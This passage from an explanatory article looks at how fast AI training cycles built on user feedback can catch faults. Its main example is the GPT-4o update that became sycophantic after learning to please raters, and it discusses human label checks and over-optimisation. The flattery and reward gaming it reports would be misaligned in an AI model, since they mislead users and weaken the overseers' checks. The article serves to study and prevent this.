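Paid labellers can also reward flattery, but a team can correct for this in ways it can't with users. It can instruct labellers to penalise flattery, test whether they follow the instruction and discard the work of those who don't.

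### What a delay can catch

Time between rounds lets a team read a sample of the labels, compare an AI judge with people and test a policy before its responses become the next round's data. OpenAI's failure suggests that time is not enough. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it wasn't retraining every few hours, and it did review the update that failed. The update did well in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial seemed to like it, a decision it later called wrong.

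The trial was a poor check because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the results it looks at in such trials, so a model that had learned to please raters should do well. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It later added one and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

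A faster cycle would have made the same fault harder to contain. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to recognise the problem. In that time, a system like Composer's would go through nine or ten versions, and one like Tab's through 24 or more, each trained on reactions to the one before. But a team that can release a new version in five hours can release a correction just as quickly, if it knows what to correct.

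How long a team needs to wait for feedback probably depends on how soon users can tell a good response from a bad one. A programmer often finds out within the hour whether an edit works, and Cursor says Composer usually gets its feedback that quickly. Someone who asks for relationship advice may not know for months whether it was good. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on Composer to become slower as it takes on longer tasks, but more informative because users will judge a finished result.

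Some checks are slow because the signal they measure is rare. Meta tested each version of its chatbot on a million prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the 9.7% gain in hearts still ran from about 1% to 19%. A smaller product might need weeks to collect that many prompts.

Training needn't stop for every check, however. Ye and Benton trained with their prompt-based judges for 50 steps at a time, then had the expert grade 100 responses to see whether true quality had fallen, because over-optimisation was hard to reverse. A company could do something similar with people. At three minutes each, 500 comparisons between the new policy and the last trusted one would take 25 labellers an hour, which fits easily into a five-hour cycle. The comparisons would measure the win rate to within about four percentage points. They would catch a general fall in quality, but might miss a fault like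 sycophancy unless the company told labellers to look for it.
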